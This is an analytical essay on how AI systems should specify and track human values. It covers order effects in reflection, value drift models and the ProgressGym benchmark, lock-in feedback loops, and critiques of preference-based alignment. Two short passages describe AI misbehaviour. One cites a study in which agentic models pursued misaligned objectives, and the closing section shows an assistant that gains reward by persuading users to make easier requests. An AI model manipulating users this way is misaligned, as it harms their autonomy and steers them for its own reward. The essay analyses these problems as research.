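All of these approaches expect some form of reflection to improve people's values, but the result may depend on the path that reflection takes. Suppose Alice rates the importance of animal suffering at 5 out of 10. One argument would move her rating halfway to 10, and another would move it halfway to 0. If she hears them in that order, her rating goes to 7.5 and then 3.75. In the opposite order, it goes to 2.5 and then 6.25. She hears the same arguments either way, but she might give up meat only in the second case. More thought may not settle her rating, because if she keeps going over the arguments in turn, it ends up swinging between about 6.7 and 3.3.

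If the order in which a person hears two arguments changes their beliefs about facts, that is a bias, and a better reasoner would consider both arguments together. An ideal reasoner reaches the same beliefs whatever order the evidence comes in. An order effect on values may not be simply a bias, because the first argument may change what the person finds important about the second.

Correcting a factual mistake can also remove someone's reason for a value judgment without determining what replaces it. Armstrong imagines someone who thinks it is fine to eat pigs because they have no souls, but wrong to defile the human body with liposuction. If she stops believing in souls, she might decide that the capacity for complex thought and suffering is what matters, and stop eating pigs. She might conclude that the idea of defilement makes no sense, and accept liposuction. Or she might keep both judgments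 and defend them as natural and traditional.

Yudkowsky's proposal treats such cases as spread, so the AI keeps the options open until people decide. This is cautious, but it may give the AI no guidance on many of the questions people most want answered. If both orders were equally likely, Armstrong's average would put Alice's rating at 5, which she would reject after hearing either order. A developer could instead test many orders and framings and rely only on the conclusions that survive nearly all of them, which would be fewer but more trustworthy.

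### When people don't converge

Even if each person's reflection had one clear result, different people might reach different results. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life could die out completely. The computer scientist's interests seem to depend on a particular culture and history, so it is hard to see how the hunter-gatherer's wishes alone would lead to them.

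Yudkowsky doesn't expect complete agreement or want to settle disagreements by majority vote. He says a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the strengths add up, each person in the minority has to care at least six times as much as each person in the majority. Checking this requires a common scale for different people's preferences, which again raises the problem of interpersonal comparison.

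*Combining individual preference utility functions* discusses the same step for Armstrong's method. The obvious approach is to weight people's reward functions by intensity and add them up, which would include preferences about how others live, such as wanting them to adopt a religion. Leaving these preferences out would avoid a conflict like that between Prude and Lewd, but it would also ignore something many people care about deeply.

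Moral graph elicitation is meant to dissolve disagreements before preferences are combined. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts are really between slogans, or between values that belong in different contexts. In their trial, participants who started with ideological answers felt as well represented as the others. About 4% of the time, the method left a conflict unresolved and produced no recommendation. However, the participants were considering what advice a chatbot should give, and two people can agree on how to support a girl who is considering an abortion while disagreeing about whether abortion should be legal.

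Klingefjord and colleagues expect some questions to have no balancing value, especially where one side's gain is the other's loss. They suggest voting on these questions or giving people separate models. So disagreements that remain after reflection still need an aggregation rule.

### Who sets the standard?

Any test of whether values have improved needs a standard, and people disagree about standards. Someone who values tradition may see long, independent reflection as a way of losing good values, while under Yudkowsky's conditions more thinking counts as an improvement. Defending Yudkowsky's choice requires a further standard, which people can also dispute.

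Klingefjord and colleagues reply that moral learning doesn't need an ultimate foundation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they justify each step locally, by showing that the new value corrects something in the old one. People often learn from their mistakes this way, and the approach is a good answer to those who demand a complete theory before calling any change an improvement. But a chain of acceptable steps can lead to a value that the person would have rejected at the start, as happens to many people who join cults. PageRank relies on such chains being sound. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

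Yudkowsky replies that people's own wishes should govern how the AI extrapolates them, and could even replace the whole procedure. This would end the regress if every reasonable starting procedure led to the same result. But a procedure that favours reflection may produce values that support using it, and so may one that favours tradition. Armstrong also lets people's values adjust his method, but only partly, because full self-reference causes new problems. Some people would reject any reward function an AI computed for them because they don't want to be told what their values are.

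*Constructive Alignment* accepts that designers must choose some standards and asks them to make those choices explicit. This seems the most realistic reply. Some standards are also much less contested than others, since people with very different values can agree that a system shouldn't spread false beliefs, hide its influence or make a change impossible to reverse. These standards detect corruption better than they identify progress, which supports Yudkowsky's view that an AI needs stronger grounds for steering people than for holding back.

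People may also accept a procedure for choosing values without agreeing on the values themselves. Before the release of ChatGPT, researchers asked 1,000 Americans how a very capable AI should get its instructions if it were a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot worker. Letting the company that made the AI decide was unpopular for all three roles. Following the users' own values was popular, except for the government adviser. The most popular option overall was for the AI to think through many possible outcomes and take the action it believed would be best for society.

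This suggests that many people are open to having an AI reason about what is good instead of following fixed values. But "best for society" lets each respondent imagine their own standard, so people who chose that option could still reject the AI's answer. A more informative survey would show people conclusions they dislike and ask whether they still accept the procedure.

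## How closely should an AI follow a society's changing values?

People's values keep changing, often for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A system that serves a whole society needs some rule for keeping up with those changes, whatever standard its developer uses to tell better values from worse ones. How fast it should follow depends on how quickly values really change and how much of the apparent change is noise.

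### How fast do values change?

When the British Social Attitudes survey began in 1983, 50% of respondents said that sexual relations between adults of the same sex were "always wrong". In the survey's 40th report, which Askew (2023) summarised for Euronews, the figure was 9%. The share who thought the law should allow an abortion if the woman doesn't want the child rose from 37% to 76%. But NatCen, which runs the survey, found that views on the state's role in the economy fluctuated over the same period and ended close to where they started.

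UK attitudes to same-sex relations didn't change steadily. According to PinkNews' *Survey* (2013), the share of people who thought them always or mostly wrong rose from 62% in 1983 to 75% in 1987, during the HIV/AIDS crisis, and then fell to 36% by 2008. The share who thought them "not wrong at all" was 17% in 1983. Church Times' *rise in acceptance of same sex relationships* gives 47% for 2012 and 64% about four years later. Brown's *Attitudes towards same-sex relations in the UK has dropped* reports 68% for 2017 and 66% for 2018, and Ekklesia gives 67% for the 40th report. On average, this share rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year, but it rose by around 4 points a year after 2012 and stayed roughly flat after 2017.

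Some of these changes are too small to interpret. The survey behind the 64% figure had 2,942 respondents. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between two such samples has a margin of about 2.5 points. The fall from 68% to 66% could therefore be chance, but the 17-point rise is too large for that. At 1.3 points a year, drift takes about two years to exceed the 2.5-point margin. A change of method can also look like drift. NatCen interviewed people in their homes until 2020 but has since asked most respondents to answer online, and people may answer sensitive questions differently when no interviewer is present (NatCen, 2025).

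A society's average views can change without anyone changing their mind. Ekklesia attributes growing support for unmarried couples living together mainly to generational change. Among Anglicans, however, acceptance of same-sex relations rose by 24 points within about five years. Generational change alone is too slow to explain that. The people who call themselves Anglican may also have changed.

Individuals' answers vary much more over short periods. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 participants chose the same patient about 99% of the time in cases where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86–88% of the time in controversial ones. If each answer was independent, two answers from the same person to a controversial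 case would differ about a fifth of the time. Few of these changes seem to be misclicks, since participants could go back before confirming a choice and did so in fewer than 2% of trials.

Noise of this kind largely cancels out across people. Suppose 60% of citizens really favour patient A, and everyone gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. A large survey will then find about 57% for A each time it is run. Noise shifts the average towards 50% by a steady amount, while drift keeps moving it. An assistant that serves one user can't average over many people, so it is more likely to mistake noise for a change of values. But instability in one person isn't always noise. Keswani and colleagues compared people whose answers and fitted decision rules were both unstable with people for whom both were stable. Models that predicted the unstable group's choices had error rates 5–16% higher, and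 these errors grew over time, which suggests that some of those people really were changing.

### A model of users, assistants and a moving target

Tomašev and colleagues modelled a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that influences them. Three lists of numbers describe each user and assistant at every step t:

- V, the user's values;
- M, the assistant's model of those values;
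- E, the values that would currently serve the user best in their social environment.

At each step, the assistant moves its model a fraction λ of the way towards the user's values:

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

The user's values change for four reasons:

V(t+1) = V(t) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + s(N(t) − V(t)) + random exploration

Learning from experience pulls the user towards E with weight w, the assistant pulls them towards M with strength α, and social influence pulls them towards N, the average values of their contacts, with strength s. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the equation α measures how strongly the assistant influences the user, not how well the assistant serves them.

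Suppose E moves by v at every step, always in the same direction. Eventually V and M also move by v per step, each a fixed distance behind. For M to move by v, λ(V − M) must equal v, so the assistant is v/λ behind the user. The user moves forward by w(E − V) and back by the assistant's pull, α(V − M) = αv/λ. The difference must also equal v, so

E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w

If everyone faces the same environment, a person's contacts are as far behind as they are, so social influence doesn't change the gap. With the default values of 0.05 for w, 0.1 for λ and 0.002 for v, the assistant is 0.02 behind the user. The user is 0.04 behind E without AI influence, 0.08 behind when α is 0.1, and 0.20 behind when α is 0.4.

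Tomašev and colleagues prove that, with this steady drift, a user's total error always rises with α. Total error is an average of the squared distances from E to V and from E to M, weighted by how often the user delegates tasks to the assistant. Users delegate less when M is a poor match for V, but that mismatch is v/λ whatever the value of α, so raising α increases both distances without changing the weights. The loss is modest at the default settings. Under the model's utility formula, exp(−2d²), a user acting on their own values gets a utility of 0.997 at a distance of 0.04 and 0.92 at 0.20.

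These lags depend heavily on E moving in a steady direction. In the simulations, E moves in a new random direction at each step, so its movements partly cancel out. The next table compares the two cases without exploration or social influence. Its last column shows how long users take to recover from a sudden jump in E.

| Influence, α | Lag with steady drift | Typical lag with random drift | Steps for the gap after a jump to halve |
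|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.014 | 75 |

Tomašev and colleagues treat the steady lag as a minimum in the random case too, but this is true only if the random moves have a trend. Influence increases the lag either way.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden shocks in a population of 1,000 users. They moved E by 0.8 and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α rose, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After a shock of 1.5, users with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with an α of 0.5 were still far from E when the simulation ended 120 steps later. These users kept relying on their assistants because M matched V well, even though both were out of date. The researchers describe these users as trapped, but they also prove that every such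 gap eventually closes. With the default settings and an α of 0.5, the gap halves about every 89 steps.

The delay can spread to institutions. In one extension, E moves towards the population's average values with strength κ, as laws and customs might. E then changes at speed v/(1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)) instead of v. If κ is 0.05, this speed is v/2 without AI influence, v/3 when α is 0.1, and v/6 when α is 0.4.

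### Is the latest environment always right?

The model assumes E is the right target, so in the model a user who is slow to follow it is always worse off. If E had followed British opinion between 1983 and 1987, an assistant that slowed the growth of hostility to gay people would have counted as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their model can't distinguish adaptive changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that a pull towards the past might protect people when the change is harmful.

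The same assumption weakens the proposed remedy, adaptive alignment, which reduces α when the user is far from E and restores it once the user has caught up. It also raises λ so that the assistant's model doesn't stay behind. In the simulations this speeds up recovery. But a real assistant would have to measure how far its user was from the best values, which requires the kind of standard that people disagree about.

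In the basic model, M is an average of values users have already held, so influence can only pull them towards the past. As a result, the best amount of influence is zero. Real assistants can also pull people in new directions. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months, and another in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views.

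In another of their extensions, each assistant's model can also move towards a fixed set of values chosen by the developer. Suppose there are two unconnected groups whose best values are +1 and −1, the developer's values are at 0, and each model moves towards the developer's values as fast as towards the user's. With the default settings, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5. Unlike the delay after a shock, this loss of diversity never goes away, even if nothing else changes.

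The model also leaves out generational change, because its population is fixed, and measurement error, because its assistants observe users' values perfectly. Both matter in the survey data and retest studies. Without measurement error, a higher λ seems to have almost no downside, although Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updates may cause oscillations.

### Testing methods on nine centuries of text

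Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe their *ProgressGym* as the first experimental framework for alignment that includes change over time. They formulate the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the system can't directly see the state, here people's current values. At each step the system asks people a question or makes a request, and their response is imperfect evidence of what they value. A utility function scores the whole history.

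Language models stand in for the people. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two versions of the model Llama 3 on that century's texts, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, making 18 historical models. They measured a model's values by asking it 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, principles and worldviews and condensing the answers into 19 scores. Each step of the benchmark is one century, and there are three tasks:

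- **Follow:** stay close to the values of the present century.
- **Predict:** get close to the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** influence people, by training the historical models on the AI's output, so that their values come close to those of later centuries.

The simplest methods, called lifelong, retrain the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive. Extrapolative methods estimate the preferences of coming centuries and train on those. First-order extrapolation continues the trend in a straight line, while second-order extrapolation also accounts for changes in the trend's rate. Each method can use RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. Higher scores in the table are better. For the first two tasks, the table shows the better result from either continuing to train the previous century's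 AI or starting afresh.

| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 4.3 | **7.0** | 23.3 | **31.7** | **38.6** | 36.7 |
| First-order | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 | failed | 36.5 |
| Second-order | **6.8** | 6.7 | **29.5** | 30.1 | failed | **39.0** |

First-order extrapolation never ranked first. With DPO, the lifelong method scored best even on predicting later values, although the method itself does not forecast them. The two failures happened because training destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. The choice between RLHF and DPO often made more difference than extrapolation did.

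The historical models are also an uncertain guide to the past. Qiu and colleagues found signs that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent, perhaps partly because Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. The sources are almost entirely in English, so they cover few cultures. The Predict and Coevolve tasks also reward closeness to whatever came later, so a method could score well by anticipating a moral decline, even though the researchers say they made no assumption about the direction of moral progress.

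### When models learn from people they have influenced

The Coevolve task includes a loop in which people shape an AI that then shapes them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies this loop. It suggests that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a population settles on views that new evidence can hardly change.

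In their mathematical model, many users and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and broadcasts the result. Users treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it partly contains their own earlier reports. Let a be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and b the weight each user gives to the AI's. With N − 1 users, lock-in occurs when

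(N − 1)ab > 1

When a user reports one unit of confidence, the AI passes it to all N − 1 users, and it returns to the AI as (N − 1)ab units. If (N − 1)ab is more than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially. Real evidence accumulates only at a constant rate, so the evidence soon makes no difference. With 100 users, weights a and b just above 0.1 are enough to cause this growth. If both are 0.11, confidence grows by 21% with each round trip, and by a factor of about 45 after twenty.

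The theorem implies that the group will almost surely settle on a wrong value, but that value may be close to the truth, since many early measurements may average out near it. The theorem also concerns a quantity with a correct answer, so applying it to values requires assuming that moral confidence builds up in the same way. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and sources of AI knowledge that don't depend on users could weaken the loop.

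They also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run by GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions taken from an online debating forum and consulted an AI authority that could see everyone's views. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. This result may be better evidence of how one language model summarises and defers than of how people behave.

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. On their main measure, this diversity turned downwards after each of three model updates, but over the whole period it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed individual heavy users, the estimated effect of updates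 on diversity was negative on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence. A user who raises fewer moral topics with a chatbot may still hold the same range of views, so the data are stronger evidence of a link between updates and what people talk about than of a link between updates and what people value.

### Giving less weight to old answers

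Ordinary preference training gives a comparison from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) replaces the Bradley–Terry model with a dynamic version in which scores depend on time. It estimates the current scores by giving old comparisons exponentially less weight. A comparison that is k periods old has γᵏ times the weight of a new one, where γ is the discount factor. As γ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary model.

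Suppose 60% of people preferred response A to response B for twelve months, but only 40% have done so in the three months since. With equal data each month, the ordinary fit still estimates support for A at 56%. Discounting older data with a monthly γ of 0.8 lowers the estimate to 50%, and a γ of 0.5 lowers it to about 42%, close to the current figure. But discounting also loses information, so the three estimates are about as precise as unweighted averages of 15, 8 and 3 months of data, respectively. The method can handle abrupt changes as well as gradual ones, but how well it converges depends on how much preferences drift.

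Dates don't show why preferences changed. If people now prefer flattering answers because last year's model flattered them, giving older preferences less weight makes the new model learn that effect faster.

### Ask again, track or extrapolate?

A developer could repeat a survey at fixed intervals, update continuously from users' behaviour, or extrapolate from past trends.

Repeating a survey works if values change little between rounds. With a survey every five years, a system would be up to 6.5 points out of date at Britain's average rate of change, and up to about 20 points at the rate after 2012. But surveys let the developer choose a representative sample, give people time to think and ask for their reasons. They can also include people who don't use the system. If non-users' values have changed in the same way as users' values, the system is less likely to be the cause of the change.

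Continuous tracking assumes that recent behaviour reflects people's values and that the system didn't produce it. It also has to balance lag against noise. Suppose a user's values drift steadily by 0.002 a step and each observation has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Learning rate, λ | Lag | Remaining noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
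| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

The best rate here is about 0.11, and it falls as observations get noisier. But people sometimes depart from their usual behaviour for a reason, not through random error. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes an employee who values transparency but withholds information from a client during negotiations because her manager tells her to. An assistant that updated quickly would conclude that she had stopped caring about transparency. Fast updating suits tastes in music better than moral commitments, which people often compromise for a while without giving them up.

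Extrapolation makes the strongest assumptions, because the trend has to continue and the values it leads to have to be good ones. In 1987, a straight line through the two British figures would have predicted that 88% of people would think same-sex relations wrong by 1991, and more than 100% by 1995. A line through the figures for 2012 and about four years later would have put full acceptance near 90% by 2022, but the figure in the 40th report was 67%. Even an accurate forecast wouldn't justify adopting future values early, just as it wouldn't for Parfit's nobleman.

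For rules that apply to everyone, periodic surveys seem the safest of the three, because people can debate a proposed change before the system adopts it. Forecasts can help decide when to hold the next survey. If opinion on a question has been moving by 4 points a year and the developer can accept an error of 5 points, the next survey should come within about 15 months. Questions on which opinion has barely moved for a decade can wait longer, unless something like the HIV/AIDS crisis occurs.

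## Are preferences the right thing to specify?

Surveys, behavioural tracking and reward learning all start from what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that preferences are useful evidence of what people value, but argue that satisfying them should not be an AI system's aim. They call the view they reject preferentism and break it into four claims:

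- people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function;
- rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility;
- an AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences;
- an AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

### What a preference leaves out

A preference shows which option someone favours but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences by judging the options against values such as health, honesty and beauty, weighing the results against one another where they can, and then deciding. If Alice's assistant knows only that she chose the salad, it can't tell whether she cares about her health, the price or the treatment of animals, and each would lead to different choices at the next restaurant.

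More data helps only if the designer restricts which utility functions to consider. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, but her behaviour fits equally well with a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else.

Sometimes people can't weigh their values against one another. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country where she would have material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 on one side would settle the choice, but here it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, so one option must rank higher or the two must be equal.

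A common defence of complete preferences is that incomplete ones cost money. Suppose someone has option A and can't compare it with B. She also can't compare B with A−, which is A with a $10 fee. It seems she could swap A for B and then B for A−, which would leave her $10 worse off. But she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this reply from work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen. She has to remember earlier offers, but that is a small burden, so a person or an AI system doesn't need a utility function to avoid exploitation. Utility functions may still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another.

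### Norms that fit the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles. They think some current training already does this, although it is described as learning preferences. The people who compare responses for RLHF usually judge which one is more helpful, truthful or harmless, so their choices are evidence about those standards rather than about what they would like for themselves.

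The distinction affects how a developer should combine the votes. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers show what they would enjoy, but are poor evidence about whether the model should generate the stories. The paper suggests that copyright holders might have a veto, and that judgments of harm might come mainly from the people it would affect, since they often know more about it.

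The proposed standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant stays uncertain about what its user wants and doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It lets the user's values change without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm others. This standard is more informative than an instruction to satisfy preferences, but it doesn't settle Alice's case. A good assistant may put Alice's deeper values ahead of an immediate request, which favours the salad, but it also respects her autonomy, which favours the burger.

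The paper proposes a contractualist answer to disagreement between people, in which norms get their authority from fair agreement among those they affect. It contrasts this with a single powerful AI system that maximises humanity's combined preferences. Finding the best plan for everyone would be computationally intractable, and no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial. The system would also concentrate enormous power, so its creators' values might prevail over everyone else's. These objections are strong against a planner for the whole world but weak against a hospital that adds up patients' utilities to allocate one kidney.

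People may also fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms people would hypothetically agree to, and that parties can run separate systems when those systems barely affect anyone else. They also expect norms to be easier to agree on than a common scale for everyone's preferences. That seems right, since drivers can accept a speed limit without agreeing on how much a minute of their time is worth. But separate systems help least when they seriously affect other people. And to predict a hypothetical agreement, someone must decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails.

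### Conventions without a shared goal

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the idea that a society has a hidden common objective for AI to discover. They think societies hold together despite deep disagreement because they have ways of resolving conflicts, such as courts, compromise and a shared sense of appropriate behaviour.

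In their account, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and a sanction is anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a large group of strangers shares a convention of sanctioning that encourages it or discourages its opposite. People can state some norms as rules, such as laws and proverbs. They notice when someone breaks other norms, such as how close to stand in a conversation, even though they can't state those norms precisely.

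What is appropriate therefore depends on the place, the people and their roles. Suppose a phone has one app for technical support and another for comedy writing, both running on the same language model. The user shows which norms she expects by choosing which app to open, so a joke that suits the comedy app may be out of place in the other. Leibo and colleagues imagine many such systems under layers of control. Users and communities adjust their own systems by approving or disapproving of the systems' behavior, companies shape the underlying models, and governments set wider limits.

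Separate systems remove the need for agreement on many questions, though the paper notes that some people may object to other people's apps existing at all. A decision that everyone must share produces winners and losers. Leibo and colleagues stress keeping the losers engaged in society, which is a good aim but doesn't determine who should win.

Appropriateness adapts better to change, because norms shift as people approve and disapprove of different things. But a system that follows norms will follow every shift, including bad ones such as the rise in hostility to gay people in Britain in the mid-1980s. The paper accepts that appropriate doesn't mean morally good, citing slavery, which societies once treated as appropriate. A widely used assistant also expresses approval and disapproval, so it may help shift the norms it is supposed to follow.

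### Values with tests attached

Norms that people can't state are hard to inspect. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) instead breaks each value down into explicit tests. Its value taxonomy has three components, (N, E, I). N is a set of nodes, each either a label such as "fairness" or a property that a computer can check. E is a set of links from general nodes to more specific ones, with the checkable properties always at the bottom. I gives each node an importance, which in the paper's example runs from −1 for a value someone opposes to 1 for one they fully support. A parent node's importance is the average of its children's.

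Their example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant that nobody should ask for much more help than she offered. This didn't suit a community of volunteers supporting older people, who mostly ask for help rather than give it, so fairness there meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The general taxonomy contains both meanings of fairness, and each community decides how important each test is. The second community assigns an importance of 0 to balancing requests with offers and 0.9 to dividing the work evenly.

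To score a community's behaviour, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the importance of each test by how well the behaviour satisfies it, and average the results. Suppose the balance of requests has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while the division of work has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The score is

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

Perfect behaviour would score only 0.75 with these weights, so scores from communities with different weights aren't directly comparable.

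The main advantage over a learned reward is that people can see the definition of fairness and argue about it. The main risk is that the formal test may not match the word it is meant to define. For example, the paper's formula for balanced give and take requires the number of requests divided by the number of offers to be greater than 1. That rewards people who ask for more help than they offer, the opposite of what the text describes. Inverting the fraction corrects the mistake, which was easy to find only because the formula is explicit.

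Averaging also hides conflict. If one interpretation of a value has an importance of 1 and another has −1, the parent gets 0, the same as a value nobody cares about. Osman and d'Inverno leave how a group should agree on its taxonomy for later work, but suggest negotiation, voting or other methods from social choice. In their longer *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), they remain neutral between psychological theories of value, partly because new values keep emerging and groups differ. For example, firefighters they worked with in Costa Rica had very different values from firefighters in Catalonia. A taxonomy can record such differences and later revisions clearly, but people still have to decide whose version applies and when to revise it.

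### Can any fixed specification be enough?

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed specification of values, whether preferences or principles, is enough to keep a highly capable, autonomous AI system aligned as its abilities and circumstances change. He considers fixed specifications adequate for many limited tools. His argument has three premises: facts don't determine values, human values are plural, and an AI system changes the contexts in which its specification has to apply.

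The gap between facts and values comes from the philosopher David Hume, who observed that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. Someone's choice of response A may reflect a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and Spizzirri says that no amount of further behavioural data can settle which. This conflates a factual question with a question of value. Asking the person again next week would provide evidence about whether her choice was a whim, but Hume's point does apply to whether her convictions should guide an AI system. It shows only that a developer has to add a value judgment, not that a specification containing one will fail.

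The premise about plural values comes from Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, no set of weights for them is correct, and no utility function represents them completely. Spizzirri argues that even a system that scores each value separately must eventually choose one action, which requires weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. But someone who can't rank two careers may reasonably pick either, and her assistant can leave the decision to her. Many other comparisons are easy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share the worry about incomparable values, but still think one person's wish to avoid severe illness should outweigh another's wish to avoid wearing a mask. Plural values are therefore a reason to leave some pairs of options unranked, which a fixed specification can do.

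The premise about changing contexts is the strongest. Suppose developers define consent as a user's explicit approval, and their assistant then becomes so close to users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The definition can't separate free consent from consent the assistant has cultivated, and new data labelled with the same definition won't reveal the problem. The example shows that a reasonable specification can fail because of the system's own success, but not that every specification must fail, since a fixed rule can refer to things that change, as when a constitution includes a procedure for amending it. Spizzirri answers that people also disagree about procedures, and that a fixed procedure may give different results in a world that AI has transformed. Both points are fair, but a procedure for revising rules will probably last longer than the rules.

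He puts most weight on the combination, because the usual remedy for each problem runs into another of the problems. Collecting more data doesn't produce stable weights if the values in the data conflict, and keeping several objectives doesn't help if their meanings shift. He claims only that the known remedies fail in this way, not that every conceivable one would. He also cites Lynch and colleagues (2025), who found that advanced models given tools and autonomy pursued misaligned objectives far more often than ordinary evaluations had suggested. This finding only weakly supports his argument, because a model can misbehave even when its specification is perfect.

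One reply appeals to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. A specification that captured those facts might never need to change, even if its application did. Spizzirri answers that realists disagree about what the facts are and that nobody would know when a specification had captured them. He lists the realist reply among those that fail, but concedes that under realism alignment becomes a problem of estimation, which a fixed framework might or might not solve. His answer therefore gives good reason to distrust any particular specification, but does not show that a fixed one must be inadequate.

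Spizzirri recommends an open specification, in which the system can revise both its objective and the concepts it uses to understand values as it continues to interact with people. Frequent retraining doesn't qualify, because the objective stays fixed between updates. As he acknowledges, an open system still needs an initial value judgment and still has to act when values conflict, so only the premise about changing contexts favours it over a fixed one. It also creates a new danger, because its values could drift or people could manipulate them. He thinks developers could observe and correct this, as adults do with children's moral development. But adults correct children by standards they already hold, and an AI system may be harder to correct than a child. Developers would also need a test to tell improvement from drift, and we lack such a test for people too.

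### The case for keeping preferences

A defender of preferences can point out that somebody has to choose the norms. People rank possible norms differently, and a ranking of norms is a preference relation. Combining those rankings into one requires an aggregation rule, so Arrow's theorem applies. Requiring unanimous agreement avoids overruling anyone but gives great power to whatever rule is already in place. Suppose readers and copyright holders are choosing among three norms for AI-written stories:

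| Norm | Readers' ranking | Copyright holders' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Free copying | 1st | 3rd |
| Copying with payment | 2nd | 2nd |
| No copying | 3rd | 1st |

If copying starts out free, readers will veto any change, and if it starts out banned, copyright holders will. Payment, the obvious compromise, therefore can't replace either rule. Contractualists can reply that fair agreement involves giving reasons, not just casting vetoes, and that nobody may reject a norm unreasonably. This could rescue the compromise, but only by adding a standard of reasonableness, which people also disagree about.

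The defence doesn't show that norms are merely preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish a procedure for making decisions from the standard that makes a decision right. Hospital managers can let citizens vote on allocation rules because voting is fair, without believing that medicine exists to satisfy voters.

Developers who specify norms may still rely on preference data. To train a model to be harmless, a developer may ask people which of two responses is less harmful and fit the Bradley–Terry model to their answers, which leaves the results sensitive to near-copies. Treating disagreement as noise makes more sense when people apply the same written standard than when they report their own tastes, but they may still disagree about what counts as harm.

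Another defence is that utility functions can represent context. The reward can be R(s, c), where s is the state and c is the context, such as the user's current request. Jokes can then score highly in the comedy app and badly in technical support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system which adds up these rewards over time gains by moving people into contexts with higher rewards. Suppose an assistant earns 2 per step on a difficult request and 5 per step on an easy one. Over ten steps, it earns 20 by working on the difficult request. If it spends the first step persuading the user to ask for something easier, it earns nothing for that step but 9 × 5 = 45 over the rest.

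The paper proposes making the assistant's preferences incomplete. The assistant would rank different ways of handling the same sequence of requests, but would have no preference between outcomes with different sequences. It would then have no reason to steer the user towards easy requests, but also no reason to avoid doing so by accident. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. It also accepts that carefully balancing utilities across contexts might remove the incentive to steer, so the example shows a problem with one way of adding context but doesn't prove that utility functions can't handle it.

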